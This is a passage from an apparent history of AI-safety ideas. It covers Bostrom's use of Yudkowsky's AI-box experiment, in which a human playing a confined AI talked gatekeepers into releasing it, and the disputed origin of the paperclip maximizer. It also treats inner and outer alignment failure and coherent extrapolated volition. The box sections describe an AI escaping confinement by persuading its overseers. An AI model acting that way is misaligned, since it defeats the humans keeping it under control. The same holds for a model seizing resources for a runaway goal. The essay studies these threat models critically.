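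Bostrom's 2003 paper brought the experiment to academic readers when the record was still two wins out of two. He wrote that even a "fettered" superintelligence, on an isolated computer with only a text interface, might persuade its handlers to release it, and added: "There is even some preliminary experimental evidence that this would be the case." A note refers to Yudkowsky's page, and the references give its web address, so the credit is "named in a note", as it was for Friendly AI.

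The credit is fair, but the description is misleading. Bostrom doesn't mention in the main text that the confined intelligence was a man typing in a chat channel, so someone who skipped the note could easily picture a laboratory study of a computer program. He also moves from saying that a superintelligence *might* get out to citing evidence that it *would*. And "preliminary" suggests that a fuller study would follow, though Yudkowsky had written that he had no time for more complicated versions and that anyone who wanted to test them would have to do so themselves.

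Two results give very little information about how often people would give in. If only 30 per cent of gatekeepers would release the AI, two in a row would still do so 9 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3), which is unusual but not astonishing. Counting all five trials hardly helps, since the standard 95 per cent confidence interval for three releases out of five runs from about 15 to 95 per cent.

Even that calculation is too generous, because it treats the gatekeepers as a random sample. Yudkowsky found the first two among people who already discussed superintelligence for fun and were willing to spend an evening playing gatekeeper. Their confidence made them good subjects for refuting overconfidence, but they don't represent trained staff who have a procedure to follow and could lose their jobs.

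The secrecy has also left room for suspicion. The LessWrong post *About the AI-Box experiment* (2011) argued that the trials established only that Yudkowsky could get a person to post a message announcing a release. That is weaker than the disputed claim, because a human player, unlike a boxed AI, can act outside the chat. Commenters correctly replied that the protocol forbids acting outside the chat, but another reasonably complained that everything rested on Yudkowsky's assurances. Even a published transcript might not have satisfied everyone, since, as someone remarked, it could be fake.

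Outright collusion seems unlikely. Shulman pointed out that if Yudkowsky had arranged his wins, it would be hard to explain why he later played and lost two expensive trials. The remaining possibility is that the gatekeepers took the game less seriously than they would have taken a real AI.

Bostrom's phrase "experimental evidence" fits poorly with the disclaimer on the page he cited, where Yudkowsky uses the phrase "strictly anecdotal evidence". Bostrom may not have seen the disclaimer, because the page has changed since it was first posted. It has a 2002 copyright date, but Yudkowsky later added Finney's suggestion, and it now mentions the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a name that dates from 2013. An archived copy from 2003 would show whether the disclaimer was there when Bostrom was writing. The word "experiment" was already in Yudkowsky's title.

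There is still a decent case for citing the trials. Bostrom's first claim was only that a superintelligence *might* talk its way out, and one genuine example is strong evidence for a claim about what is possible. The result also surprised Finney, who wrote that he would never have believed that people with a seemingly firm commitment would change their minds so quickly. Evidence that surprises a sensible observer should change his opinion at least a little.

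Moreover, a guard doesn't have to be bad at his job for the box to fail. If each conversation carried an independent 1 per cent chance of release, the chance of at least one release in a hundred conversations would be

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

Shulman reasonably objected that other measures could discourage an AI from trying, or stop it from getting a hundred attempts. Still, the calculation shows why a success rate that would be unimpressive in a debating contest might be alarming in a security system.

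Bostrom's argument did not depend on the trials, which he introduced with "even" and discussed in only one sentence. With a few more words, he could have accurately said that in two informal trials a person playing the AI had persuaded the gatekeeper to release him.

Researchers have since run controlled studies of AI persuasion. Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, found that when the model had some personal information about its opponent in a short online debate, the odds that the opponent ended up agreeing more were about 81 per cent higher than against a human debater. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, reported that AI systems outdid debate champions and raised nearly three times as much in donations as professional canvassers. These results support the idea that a machine can out-argue people, but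 the studies measured opinions on public issues and small gifts to charity, which are quite different from a guard's decision to break his one rule.

### The 2012 paper and *Superintelligence*

FHI's next substantial treatment of confinement was a paper on "oracle" AIs, which would act on the world only by answering questions. *Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) lists "The AI-box experiment" under Yudkowsky's name and gives the Singularity Institute as its publisher, although the page is on his personal website. The journal cites works by author and date, so his surname appears in the body of the paper, which makes the credit slightly more visible than it was in 2003. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom also thank Yudkowsky, who played the AI in the experiment, and Shulman, one of the gatekeepers who released him.

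The paper's argument depends little on the experiment. The paper argues that a confined superintelligence would remain dangerous because of what it could work out and do, and it could have made the same case if nobody had ever played the game.

Stuart Armstrong, the paper's first author, described the trials better when he wrote about oracles again some years later. He called them "informal experiments" in which the AI's player had succeeded surprisingly often. But he put this in a footnote that linked to LessWrong's wiki and named nobody, which was worse credit than the earlier paper had given.

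Bostrom cites the 2002 page under Yudkowsky's name in the back matter of *Superintelligence* (2014). He argues against relying on human gatekeepers on the general ground that people are not secure systems, least of all against a superintelligent persuader. Yudkowsky's imaginary speaker had made the same point in 2002, saying "Humans are not secure."

The references in Bostrom's 2003 paper, the oracle paper and the book all lead to the same page. It still lists only two trials, both won by Yudkowsky, because he never got around to adding the other three.

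## The paperclip maximizer

In 2003 Bostrom credited Yudkowsky in notes for friendliness and for the AI-box trials. In the same six pages he described a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips, and credited nobody for the idea. Journalists and historians mostly treat the example as Bostrom's, but Yudkowsky believes he thought of it first. The oldest dated text is Yudkowsky's, by a few months, but this doesn't settle who was first because Bostrom may have written his version before he presented it.

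### Two texts from 2003

The earliest known use is in a message from Yudkowsky to the Extropians list on 11 March 2003. He was apparently answering someone who imagined that hostile AIs would at least have some interesting or admirable qualities. Yudkowsky replied that he would be less disturbed if he expected that, but he expected "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips".

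He didn't explain how an AI might come to want this or what it would do to the rest of the world, and he didn't name the machine. In the same thread he gave a more technical example, AIXI-tl, which is a limited version of AIXI, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it, so AIXI-tl considers only programs up to a certain length that finish within a certain time. Yudkowsky thought AIXI-tl showed that a system could be "superhumanly effectual, unalterably hostile, and nonsentient". The example doesn't involve paperclips, since AIXI-tl pursues reward, and they seem to have been a throwaway illustration in this exchange.

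The first of Bostrom's two uses of paperclips is in his list of ways in which superintelligence differs from other technologies, under the heading that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. He begins with a machine that is content to serve humanity, or one particular person, and has no wish to free itself. He then says it is equally possible for a superintelligence to have a goal that is "completely arbitrary, such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible". Such a machine would resist any attempt to change its goal. Bostrom uses both examples to argue that people should not expect a machine to want what a person in its position would want.

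Bostrom returns to the paperclips near the end, when he discusses the risks of building a superintelligence. A well-meaning team might make "a big mistake in designing its goal system" and end up with a machine that converts the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. In later retellings, the machine usually fills the universe with paperclips, but Bostrom was right to put factories first, because while there is still matter left to use, a new factory will eventually yield more paperclips than could be made directly from its metal.

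So Yudkowsky has the oldest known mention of the paperclips, and Bostrom has the oldest known version of the story.

### Dating Bostrom's paper

Bostrom's paper is in the proceedings of a conference on systems research and cybernetics held in Baden-Baden, Germany, from 28 July to 2 August 2003. The Internet Archive's copy of his homepage from 29 July has no link to the paper, but the copy from 5 August does, which suggests that he put it online just after the conference. The archive's copies of the paper from August 2003, December 2003 and April 2004 are identical, so he didn't add the paperclip example during those months.

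A forum user had an AI model search for these archive dates, so anyone who needs an exact day should check them by hand. An error of a week would matter little here, because Yudkowsky's message came more than four months before the conference.

The larger difficulty is that authors write papers before they present them. Bostrom cites Yudkowsky's page on the AI-box experiment, which Yudkowsky wrote after the second trial in July 2002, so Bostrom can't have finished the paper before then. He also dates *Creating Friendly AI* to 2003. That is probably the year he looked at the website, which would mean he was still working on his references in 2003. Papers for a conference that opens in July are usually due some months earlier.

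Bostrom could therefore have written the paperclip passages at any time between the second half of 2002 and the summer of 2003, and Yudkowsky's message falls in the middle of that period. A reliably dated early draft, or an email that mentions the example, could easily reverse the order, but no such draft seems to be public.

### What Yudkowsky remembers

Yudkowsky gave his fullest account of the example's origin in February 2018, on the writer Sam Harris's podcast. In MIRI's transcript, *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI”* (2018), Harris asks whether the example originated with Bostrom. Yudkowsky answers, "As far as I know, it's me," then adds, "It could still be Bostrom." He had asked somebody to search the archives of the mailing list where the idea had plausibly begun. If it did begin there, he said, he was the first to mention paperclips.

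This careful answer rests mainly on the search. It includes no independent reason to think that the idea began on a mailing list rather than in a private conversation or in one of Bostrom's drafts.

Yudkowsky also described the argument in which he remembered using the example. Somebody had asked what right people have to constrain minds more intelligent than themselves, since such minds would create something worthwhile even if humans couldn't understand it. Yudkowsky sympathised but disagreed about what would happen. He feared that such an AI would end up with a "randomly rolled utility function", which it could satisfy best by making a particular tiny molecular shape that looked like a paperclip.

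The March 2003 message only partly matches this recollection. Yudkowsky was answering someone with a rosier view of hostile AIs, and he used paperclips to stand for something worthless. But the message does not mention the random utility function or the molecular shapes.

He repeated those details in December 2018, when he wrote on Twitter that the example was about "utter alignment failure". In February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find his original message, probably sent to the Extropians list or SL4, about losing control of an AI's utility function and ending up with "tiny molecules shaped like paperclips". He evidently didn't think the March message was the original, and nobody seems to have claimed the money.

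The AI model that dated Bostrom's paper also looked for earlier mentions and found none in the Extropians archive or in more than 21,000 SL4 messages. The oldest SL4 discussion it found is from June 2004, when subscribers already treated the example as familiar. The failed search is weak evidence that there was no earlier mention. A search for "paperclip" would miss "paper clips", the early Extropians messages were private, and the original might have been in a chat or a personal email.

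Bostrom doesn't seem to have given a comparable account of where he got the example, so the only testimony comes from the other person with a claim to it, who openly says he may be wrong.

### Older relatives

The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people who start a machine they can't then interfere with had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really want. He compared such machines to the magic in old stories, which grants a wish exactly as worded. Programmers who ask a machine for too many paperclips would illustrate his warning.

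Closer parallels to the paperclip maximizer involve mathematics. The standard textbook by Russell and Norvig attributes one to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who suggested that a program designed to prove the Riemann hypothesis might take over the Earth's resources to build more powerful computers. Yudkowsky discussed a version in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), with the solar system in place of the Earth.

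Bostrom gave a similar example in *Existential Risks*, the 2002 paper that he cites in 2003. He imagined people asking a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. He attributed this to programmers mistakenly raising a subgoal to the status of a supergoal. The person wanted the answer only as part of a life that he wanted to go on living, but the machine's only goal was to get it. Yudkowsky also used the terms "supergoal" and "subgoal", and had been writing about confusions between them since 2000.

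By 2002, then, both men were telling nearly the same story in nearly the same terms, but with goals of different value. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is worth having, so the machine in the calculator story sacrifices an absurd amount for something good, whereas a universe full of paperclips is pure waste. This makes the paperclip version a better answer to anyone who hopes that a more intelligent successor would at least put the universe to some good use.

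It also narrows the dispute to who chose paperclips. Both men already had the general idea of a runaway goal in 2003, so neither took it from the other that year.

### A precise definition

Later writers turned the example into a definition. Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, a reference article that he wrote with others, describes an agent that always takes the action it believes will lead to the most paperclips. More exactly, its utility depends on how many paperclips there are and how long each one lasts:

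U = T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ

Here n is the number of paperclips that ever exist, and T₁ is the number of seconds the first one lasts. Suppose the agent could make either a million paperclips that rust away in 10 years or 100,000 that last 1,000 years. The first option gives 10 million paperclip-years and the second gives 100 million, so the agent would make fewer paperclips and look after them.

A paperclip maximizer won't give up its goal, for the reason Bostrom gave in 2003. It will want energy, raw materials and scientific knowledge because they are useful for making almost anything. It could also use the atoms in human bodies for something else, though it bears humans no ill will.

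Many people find it hard to believe that anything so intelligent could have such a stupid goal. On the podcast, Yudkowsky answered them by imagining that a powerful being called Omega offers humanity a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip people make. People would become very good at making paperclips. They would still grow food and do research, because starving or ignorant people make fewer paperclips, and they would defend themselves against anyone who tried to stop them. None of this would require them to become less intelligent. An AI that valued paperclips for their own sake could follow the same plans without being paid.

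The argument shows that intelligence can serve a pointless goal, but not that AI developers are likely to produce a system that has one, which depends on how they build it. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) named the general claim the orthogonality thesis: more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. His "completely arbitrary" paperclips of 2003 were an earlier example. Yudkowsky accepts the thesis but doubts the name, because "orthogonal" suggests that intelligence and goals never affect each other. People may well come to value different things as they become more intelligent, though a paperclip maximizer would not.

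Yudkowsky's definition doesn't specify where the goal came from, so it applies whether or not the agent's makers intended it to maximize paperclips. Much of the later dispute is about the goal's origin.

### Outer and inner alignment failure

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by the AI researcher Evan Hubinger and colleagues, named two ways an AI can end up with the wrong goal. In an outer alignment failure, the designers specify the wrong goal. In an inner alignment failure, training produces a system that pursues a goal other than the one they specified.

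Suppose the owner of a paperclip company tells her engineers to build an AI that maximizes the number of paperclips, and they succeed. She wanted to make money and stay alive, but the engineers specified only the number of paperclips. The AI does exactly what they specified and destroys everything else she cares about, an outer alignment failure.

Now suppose the company makes something else, and the engineers want an AI that satisfies its customers. They train it by rewarding it for each satisfied customer, and a small curl appears on a screen each time they do. An AI that wants satisfied customers and one that wants curls will behave the same way as long as satisfying a customer is the only way to get a curl, so the engineers can't tell which they have. If it wants curls, it will stop needing customers once it is powerful enough to make curls itself. If satisfying a customer takes a kilogram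 of material and a metal curl takes a millionth of a gram, the AI can make a billion curls from the material needed to satisfy one customer. The curls look like tiny paperclips, but the AI makes them because of an inner alignment failure, not because anyone at the company mentioned paperclips.

Yudkowsky's later versions use such small shapes because an AI whose utility depends on the number of objects gets more from each gram by making them as small as it can. He has since said that the smallness is likely but not essential, and that giant mechanical clocks would serve his argument just as well, so long as they were worthless from any reasonable point of view.

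Yudkowsky's 2018 account comes close to describing inner alignment failure. On the podcast he insisted that nobody at Google would be foolish enough to tell an AI to make paperclips. He also thought it silly to imagine the AI in a paperclip factory waking up and taking over, since the first such AI would come from a research laboratory trying to build one. He thought the hard part was giving an AI any particular goal and making sure it kept that goal.

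The distinction people often draw between the two examples, that Bostrom's is about outer alignment failure and Yudkowsky's about inner, is hard to find in what either of them wrote in 2003. Yudkowsky doesn't mention in his message where the AI's goal came from. Neither does Bostrom in his first passage, where the goal only has to be possible.

In his second passage he blames the programmers, but he doesn't say that they asked for paperclips. He describes "well-meaning" people whose mistake in designing a goal system "could result" in a machine whose goal is paperclips. The mistake could have been a badly worded goal, or a design fault that produced a goal nobody had in mind. In fact it is hard to see why a well-meaning team would deliberately make paperclips the top goal of a superintelligence.

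The rest of the paper does lean towards outer failure. Bostrom says that it is up to the designers to specify the machine's original motivations, worries about "infelicitous wording", and warns people to be careful what they wish for. He also recommends a machine with an explicit top goal. If programmers write that goal in directly, no training process can give the machine a different one, so inner failure can't arise in the usual way. The distinction between outer and inner failure came later and concerns trained systems, which Bostrom wasn't describing.

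Yudkowsky's May 2004 paper on coherent extrapolated volition comes nearest to it. He writes there that the smiley-face AI "may acquire a utility function" through its training. The example has training, an acquired goal and tiny worthless shapes, but it is still a mixture, because making people smile was a poor thing to ask for.

The same paper mentions paperclips again a few pages later, but for a different purpose. Fred, an imaginary hunter-gatherer who has never heard of a paperclip or a solar system, still wouldn't want anyone to build an AI that covered the solar system with paperclips. Yudkowsky uses this as an example of an obviously bad outcome and doesn't explain how it might come about.

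| Text | Where the goal comes from | What the machine makes |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, March 2003 | Not stated | An infinite number of paperclips |
| Bostrom, 2003, on motives | Not stated | As many paperclips as possible |
| Bostrom, 2003, on risks | A mistake in designing the goal system | Paperclip factories, on Earth and then in space |
| Yudkowsky, 2004, on training | Training to make humans smile | Tiny smiley faces |
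| Yudkowsky, 2004, on Fred | Not stated | Paperclips across the solar system |
| Yudkowsky, 2018 | In effect, chance | Tiny molecular shapes like paperclips |

Yudkowsky may have combined the two examples from 2004 in his memory, giving the paperclips the history he originally wrote for the smiley faces. That would explain why nobody can find the message he remembers. But this is only a guess, and the message could still turn up.

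### From paperclips to squiggles

For years, LessWrong's old wiki credited Bostrom with the paperclip maximizer. Its page *Paperclip maximizer* contains the words "First described by Bostrom (2003)" and lists his paper among its references. A bibliography entry copied from the LessWrong page, *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), still has the same wording.

On 27 October 2022 Yudkowsky complained on Twitter that people had misunderstood the example and that the lesson they usually drew from it was false. In January 2023 a baffled LessWrong user, No77e, started a thread called *What's wrong with the paperclips scenario?*. Bostrom's book, popular videos and introductions to AI risk had all used the example in the way Yudkowsky was rejecting.

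In the replies, one commenter agreed that the story teaches little if the danger is only that somebody might give an AI a stupid goal. He preferred to read it as a warning about Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people (or machines) aim at it. Another thought the example did harm because nobody would really build a paperclip maximizer, and people who noticed this might dismiss AI risk altogether. A more sceptical commenter argued that the machine is dangerous only because its designers gave it no other primary goals, such as obeying people or shutting down when told to, so it hardly matters what the machine makes.

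Someone also asked why Yudkowsky had waited so long. If nearly everyone had drawn a false lesson from a famous example, he could have corrected them on his popular blog a decade earlier. The question is fair, since his own posts had not helped. His 2008 post *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* used a paperclip maximizer from another dimension, whose goal did not result from any human mistake.

By 5 April 2023 LessWrong had renamed the page *Squiggle Maximizer*, with "formerly 'Paperclip maximizer'" after the new title. The revision history shows that editors changed the account of the idea's origin twice. One edit replaced "First described by Bostrom" with a statement, given without a source, that Yudkowsky and Bostrom had first discussed the idea in conversations around 2003. The same edit changed the paperclips to "paperclip-shaped-molecular-squiggles" and added a historical note that the intended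 lesson had been about inner alignment failure. A later edit removed the mention of the conversations and attributed the idea to Yudkowsky's message to the Extropians list.

The later edit also improved the historical note. The note had given the original lesson as fact, but it now said that Yudkowsky "has since stated" what the lesson was, which is all the evidence supports. However, the editors kept Bostrom's 2003 words about turning the Earth and "increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories, so the page credited Yudkowsky with the idea but explained it with Bostrom's version.

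Critics of the renaming objected that the paperclip maximizer and the squiggle maximizer are different ideas. The first is about a machine that does exactly what somebody foolishly asked, the second is about a machine with a goal nobody asked for, and both stories are worth having, whatever Yudkowsky meant in 2003. The critics also disliked seeing old posts about paperclips relabeled. Their objection seems right, because although "squiggle" is a useful name for what Yudkowsky now wants to say, the record from 2003 gives no reason to treat the paperclip version as a corruption of it.

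### Four explanations

The simplest explanation is that Yudkowsky thought of the example and Bostrom picked it up from him. Yudkowsky has the earliest dated text, and Bostrom was reading him, since the paper cites two of Yudkowsky's works. If that is what happened, Bostrom's credit to Yudkowsky counts as "cited only for another point". Bostrom needn't have been hiding anything. The paper has eight short notes, mostly to support claims, and few authors would add one for an illustration that takes up half a sentence. However, there is no sign that he saw the March message or an earlier one like it. He had posted to the Extropians list in 1998, but that doesn't prove he was still reading it five years later.

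Bostrom could also have thought of it first. If he drafted the paper in late 2002 or early 2003 and showed it to Yudkowsky, or mentioned the example to him, Yudkowsky might have repeated it on the list without thinking about where he had heard it. His offhand tone would fit that, but it would fit equally well if he had invented the example on the spot or had used it before. There is no direct evidence of such a private exchange before 11 March 2003. Yudkowsky would also have to be wrong in thinking the idea was his, which is a common enough mistake.

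The example may have come out of a conversation between Bostrom and Yudkowsky, as the LessWrong page briefly claimed. That would explain why two texts appeared within months of each other and why neither man credited the other, since people often forget who said something first. But almost any set of documents would fit this story. Yudkowsky didn't mention such a conversation on the podcast, even when he conceded that the idea might be Bostrom's. The one documented chat from that year, when Bostrom was a guest on SL4's chat channel on 18 September 2003, came too late to be the source.

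Or they each thought of it separately. Paperclips are cheap, familiar and proverbially dull, and both men needed an example of something worthless that a machine could make in huge numbers. How surprising would the coincidence be? Suppose, purely for illustration, that a writer in their position would choose paperclips 40 per cent of the time and each of 12 other objects, such as buttons or thumbtacks, 5 per cent of the time. The chance that two writers would independently choose the same object is

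0.40² + 12 × 0.05² = 0.16 + 0.03 = 0.19

That is about one in five, so a coincidence is quite possible. Still, the example could have used another object, as later writers did with an AI that collects stamps.

The 2003 texts are too vague about the origin of the AI's goal to support the argument that Bostrom and Yudkowsky invented the example independently. Some people have argued this because the two used the example to teach different lessons, but the difference comes mostly from later accounts.

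The example seems more likely to have passed between Yudkowsky and Bostrom than to have occurred to each independently within a few months, because they shared so many readers, venues and other examples. The March message makes Yudkowsky a somewhat more likely source than Bostrom, but a dated draft from Bostrom could change that.

### The factory in *Superintelligence*

Whoever thought of the paperclip maximizer, Bostrom did most to spread it among academics. He republished his paper in *Review of Contemporary Philosophy* in 2006, and the philosopher Susan Schneider included it in her 2009 anthology *Science Fiction and Philosophy*. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* then brought the idea to a much larger audience.

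In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses paperclips to make two separate points, much as he had in 2003. When he explains the orthogonality thesis, the paperclip maximizer appears beside machines whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the beach at Boracay or to calculate the digits of pi. These are the "completely arbitrary" goals he described in 2003, and he doesn't need to explain how a machine might acquire them.

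In a later chapter, on how a superintelligence could go disastrously wrong, he does explain. An AI that manages production in a factory is given the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and converts the Earth and then much of the observable universe into paperclips. This is plainly an outer alignment failure, since the machine pursued the goal somebody gave it. The vague "mistake" of 2003 has become a bad instruction. This version is also very close to the one Yudkowsky complained about on the podcast four years later, when he said people had distorted the original as they passed it on.

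Bostrom calls this kind of disaster infrastructure profusion, in which a machine turns everything within reach into equipment for achieving its goal. He then asks whether a more modest goal would prevent it. Suppose the AI only has to make at least one million paperclips, so that its utility is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. After making a million, it still can't be absolutely certain that it counted correctly or that its senses are accurate. If making another thousand would raise its estimated chance of success from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent, its expected utility would rise from 0.999 to 0.9999. Since the goal includes no penalty for extra paperclips, the AI would keep making them.

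Asking for exactly one million paperclips doesn't help, because the AI can still use unlimited resources to check its count. Bostrom also considers an AI that settles for any plan with, say, a 95 per cent chance of success. It might choose a harmless plan, but it could also choose to convert the Earth into factories, since that would meet the same standard.

These arguments about how to word a goal are useful regardless of who first thought of paperclips. Yudkowsky's later version of the problem would remain even if the goal were worded perfectly, because the machine might end up pursuing a different one.

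## Coherent extrapolated volition

Even if programmers could give a superintelligence any goal and be sure that it would keep it, they would still have to choose the goal. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that they have the AI work out what humankind would want under better conditions, and act on that where people's wishes agree. He was describing what he would do if he ever solved the harder parts of Friendly AI, and he worried that readers would find this part too entertaining. Subscribers to the SL4 mailing list had to donate to the Singularity Institute before speculating there about what humanity would turn out to want, at $10 for 48 hours or $1,000 for a pass lasting until the Singularity.

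### Fred and the two boxes

Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Anyone who knows this and hands him box A has done what he asked without helping him. Fred wanted the box with the diamond, and he will wish he had chosen box B.

In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is to ask for box A, but his *volition* is to have box B, because he would have asked for it if he had known the diamond was there. Knowing Fred's volition doesn't settle how to help him. A friend could explain the mistake, open both boxes, quietly move the diamond into box A, or let Fred get it wrong so that he chooses more carefully next time.

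Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, so he would need years of education before he could say what he wants the code of a Friendly AI to look like. Today's Fred might not recognise the man he would become, and different possible Freds would write different programs. In the example with the boxes, the better-informed Fred is so similar to the real one that people don't notice they are imagining him.

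Yudkowsky calls any procedure for getting from the real Fred to his volition a "dynamic". He admits that the name guarantees nothing, since somebody could imagine Fred as a potted plant, interpret the waving of his leaves, and call that a dynamic too.

Yudkowsky also saw how easily people could abuse the idea. He thinks a person helping a friend should do only what the friend would readily agree to. If Fred has heard the argument and still says no, the helper should accept his answer, and nobody should trust a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. Yudkowsky makes an exception for very powerful machines, because a genie that warned Fred and then granted a fatal wish would be little better than a murderer. The exception is reasonable only if the machine is much better than people at extrapolating Fred's volition, which Fred has no way to check.

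### The definition, clause by clause

Yudkowsky's full definition, offered "in poetic terms", lists four improvements to people, then two limits on what the AI may conclude, and finally two rules about the procedure itself.

"Knew more" is the case of the diamond, where correcting a false belief changes the request.

"Thought faster" also covers thinking better. For example, someone might want to use an elaborate system of ropes and sticks to get a banana, but would prefer a simple method that needs three ropes and a teddy bear after another week's thought.

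The clause "were more the people we wished we were" deals with bad desires. Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. An AI that could read Fred's mind finds that he simply hates Steve and made up the reason. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his own. With less hatred he would be horrified by the plan, so the AI doesn't count the murder as part of his volition. This clause is the main safeguard against immoral desires, and it depends on people wanting to be better than they are.

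Yudkowsky included the phrase "had grown up farther together" because he wanted the AI to work out what people would become by interacting with one another, not what each would become after making every decision alone. He reasoned that people argue with and learn from one another, and that some of this makes them nicer.

How far the AI may act depends on whether the extrapolation "converges rather than diverges" and whether people's wishes "cohere rather than interfere". If the future depends on choices humanity hasn't made yet, the AI leaves the options open and waits. If people's improved wishes conflict, it has much less licence to act.

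The definition ends with "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated, interpreted as we wish that interpreted". The first half lets people exclude some of their own desires, as in Bostrom's example of an alcoholic who wants a drink and also wants not to want it. The second half lets the procedure rewrite or replace itself, and if humanity would rather not have such an AI, it should shut down.

Yudkowsky considered this ability to correct itself a large advantage over giving an AI a fixed list of moral principles. He imagined human values as made up of 245 components. Programmers who copied the first ten perfectly would still build a machine that ignored the other 235, and nobody would be able to change its values.

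### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky uses three quantities, which he calls ad hoc, to describe how far an AI should trust an extrapolation.

*Spread* is unpredictability. There is no spread if the AI can tell whether you will want a banana tomorrow, but there is some if it can only give a 30 per cent chance that you will.

*Muddle* is self-contradiction. You would turn down the banana if somebody gave it to you and complain indignantly if nobody did.

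*Distance* is how difficult it would be to explain your volition to you as you are now. At short distance, you would agree as soon as you heard the explanation, as Fred would about box B. At medium distance, you would need a long education before the answer seemed obvious, as with Fred's wish not to kill Steve. At long distance, you wouldn't understand the answer at all.

More spread, muddle or distance in the extrapolation should make the AI more reluctant to act, especially when the instruction is "do this" rather than "don't do that". Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that people's far wiser future selves will attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody today can follow. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. If the extrapolation becomes too chaotic,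 a young AI should leave the question pending, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

### Sixty per cent against ten

Coherence is strong agreement among people whose improved wishes are predictable and consistent, with no strong opposition. Yudkowsky says it is "not a simple question of a majority vote", because it also depends on how strongly people feel and how settled their views are. A strong, unmuddled preference of 10 per cent of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference of 60 per cent.

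He gives no formula, but some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose everyone's wish counts from 0 to 1 according to its strength and clarity. The 60 per cent have a vague preference worth 0.1 each, the 10 per cent have a firm one worth 0.8, and everyone else is indifferent. Then the two sides weigh

60 × 0.1 = 6 and 10 × 0.8 = 8

The 10 per cent have only countered the majority, which is meant to be easier than creating coherence. This does not give them the right to run things. The AI needs less agreement to prevent a narrowly defined outcome than to steer humanity into one.

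### If people never agree

SL4 subscribers often asked how the AI would force people's wishes to cohere. Yudkowsky answered that it wouldn't, and that it might find there was nothing humanity wanted in this sense. He still expected a fair amount of agreement, because many disputes rest on factual errors or poor thinking, which the first two clauses should reduce. He also argued that hatreds tend to cancel out because each side hates the other, while the wishes of Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who loved everyone, add up. This argument shows only that goodwill would add up if enough people had it.

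The AI does not need to predict each person exactly. It might be 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree on something, without being sure about anyone in particular.

Hibbard objected in 2005 that a prediction covers a range of possible futures, and that a single volition might not hold across all of them. Yudkowsky had partly allowed for this with the idea of spread. Hibbard's stronger objection was that if the AI finds no agreement and declines to go ahead, somebody else can still build a dangerous one. Yudkowsky had written that the programmers could always call off the launch and leave humanity "no worse off than before". But he also thought humanity was heading for destruction by somebody's careless AI, and calling off the launch would not prevent that.

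Yudkowsky let the programmers try again with another reasonable definition of what humanity wants, but thought three attempts should be enough. He thought a team that went through sixteen definitions looking for a good one would be incompetent, even if it saved the human species.

A deeper worry is that human values may contradict themselves in ways that no amount of thought can repair. Häggström (2014), a Swedish mathematician, offered a possible example in a series of blog posts about *Superintelligence*. Most people would hate a future in which everyone lies in bed with electrodes stimulating the brain's pleasure centres, because nobody would have anything to strive for. So they want a future in which something is still missing. But if the missing thing is worth striving for, a future that supplied it would be better, and the same is true of whatever is missing from that one. These improvements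 may lead back to the beds and electrodes. Häggström didn't know how serious the problem was.

Disagreement about values would make it difficult for an AI to find the best future, but the AI could still rule out futures that nearly everybody would hate. When the philosopher Rebecca Roache suggested that blending everyone's values might be like mixing everyone's favourite dishes, Bostrom replied that people who disagree about dinner can still agree that it shouldn't be poisonous. The drawback is that the less people agree on, the less the AI can do beyond preventing disasters. Yudkowsky would probably have accepted this, since he guessed that people would want "emergency first aid" and would prefer to decide their own futures.

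### Whose wishes count

Yudkowsky would start with the people alive when the AI is switched on and let their combined volition decide whether to include others, such as chimpanzees, in the next round. He considered giving each individual a separate AI-granted wish, which would avoid a tyranny of the majority. He rejected this as a starting point because a collective procedure can choose to become an individual one but not the reverse, so programmers who began with individual wishes would have to get the rules permanently right on the first try. He also worried that an AI that faithfully extrapolated only what a six-month-old wants might produce a very clever baby that never became a human adult.

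Yudkowsky admitted that a collective procedure could go badly wrong. If only 20 per cent of people cared about fairness, the other 80 per cent might permit anyone with a computer to create conscious beings and torture them, or might vote to exclude the 20 per cent altogether. One questioner thought that some rights should be safe from any vote. Yudkowsky replied that an AI could learn about such rights only from people. He said that if he wrote down ten himself, he would get at least three wrong.

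As a remedy, he considered a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and return a single yes or no. He wasn't sure about this either, because a Last Judge might reject an unfamiliar but good future, just as an American from 1800 who saw the year 2000 might be horrified by interracial marriage.

Bostrom adds embryos, people with severe dementia, the dead, people not yet born, digital minds and extraterrestrials to the list of hard cases. He suggests starting with living adults and letting them include others. But if the AI acts only on broad agreement, a selfish minority might block protection for animals or digital minds, and the result might be "morally rotten". He replies in a note that if humanity's improved wishes excluded these beings, their moral status would perhaps be doubtful. This reply is weak, because he says elsewhere in the chapter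 that the proposal may have no necessary link with what is valuable.

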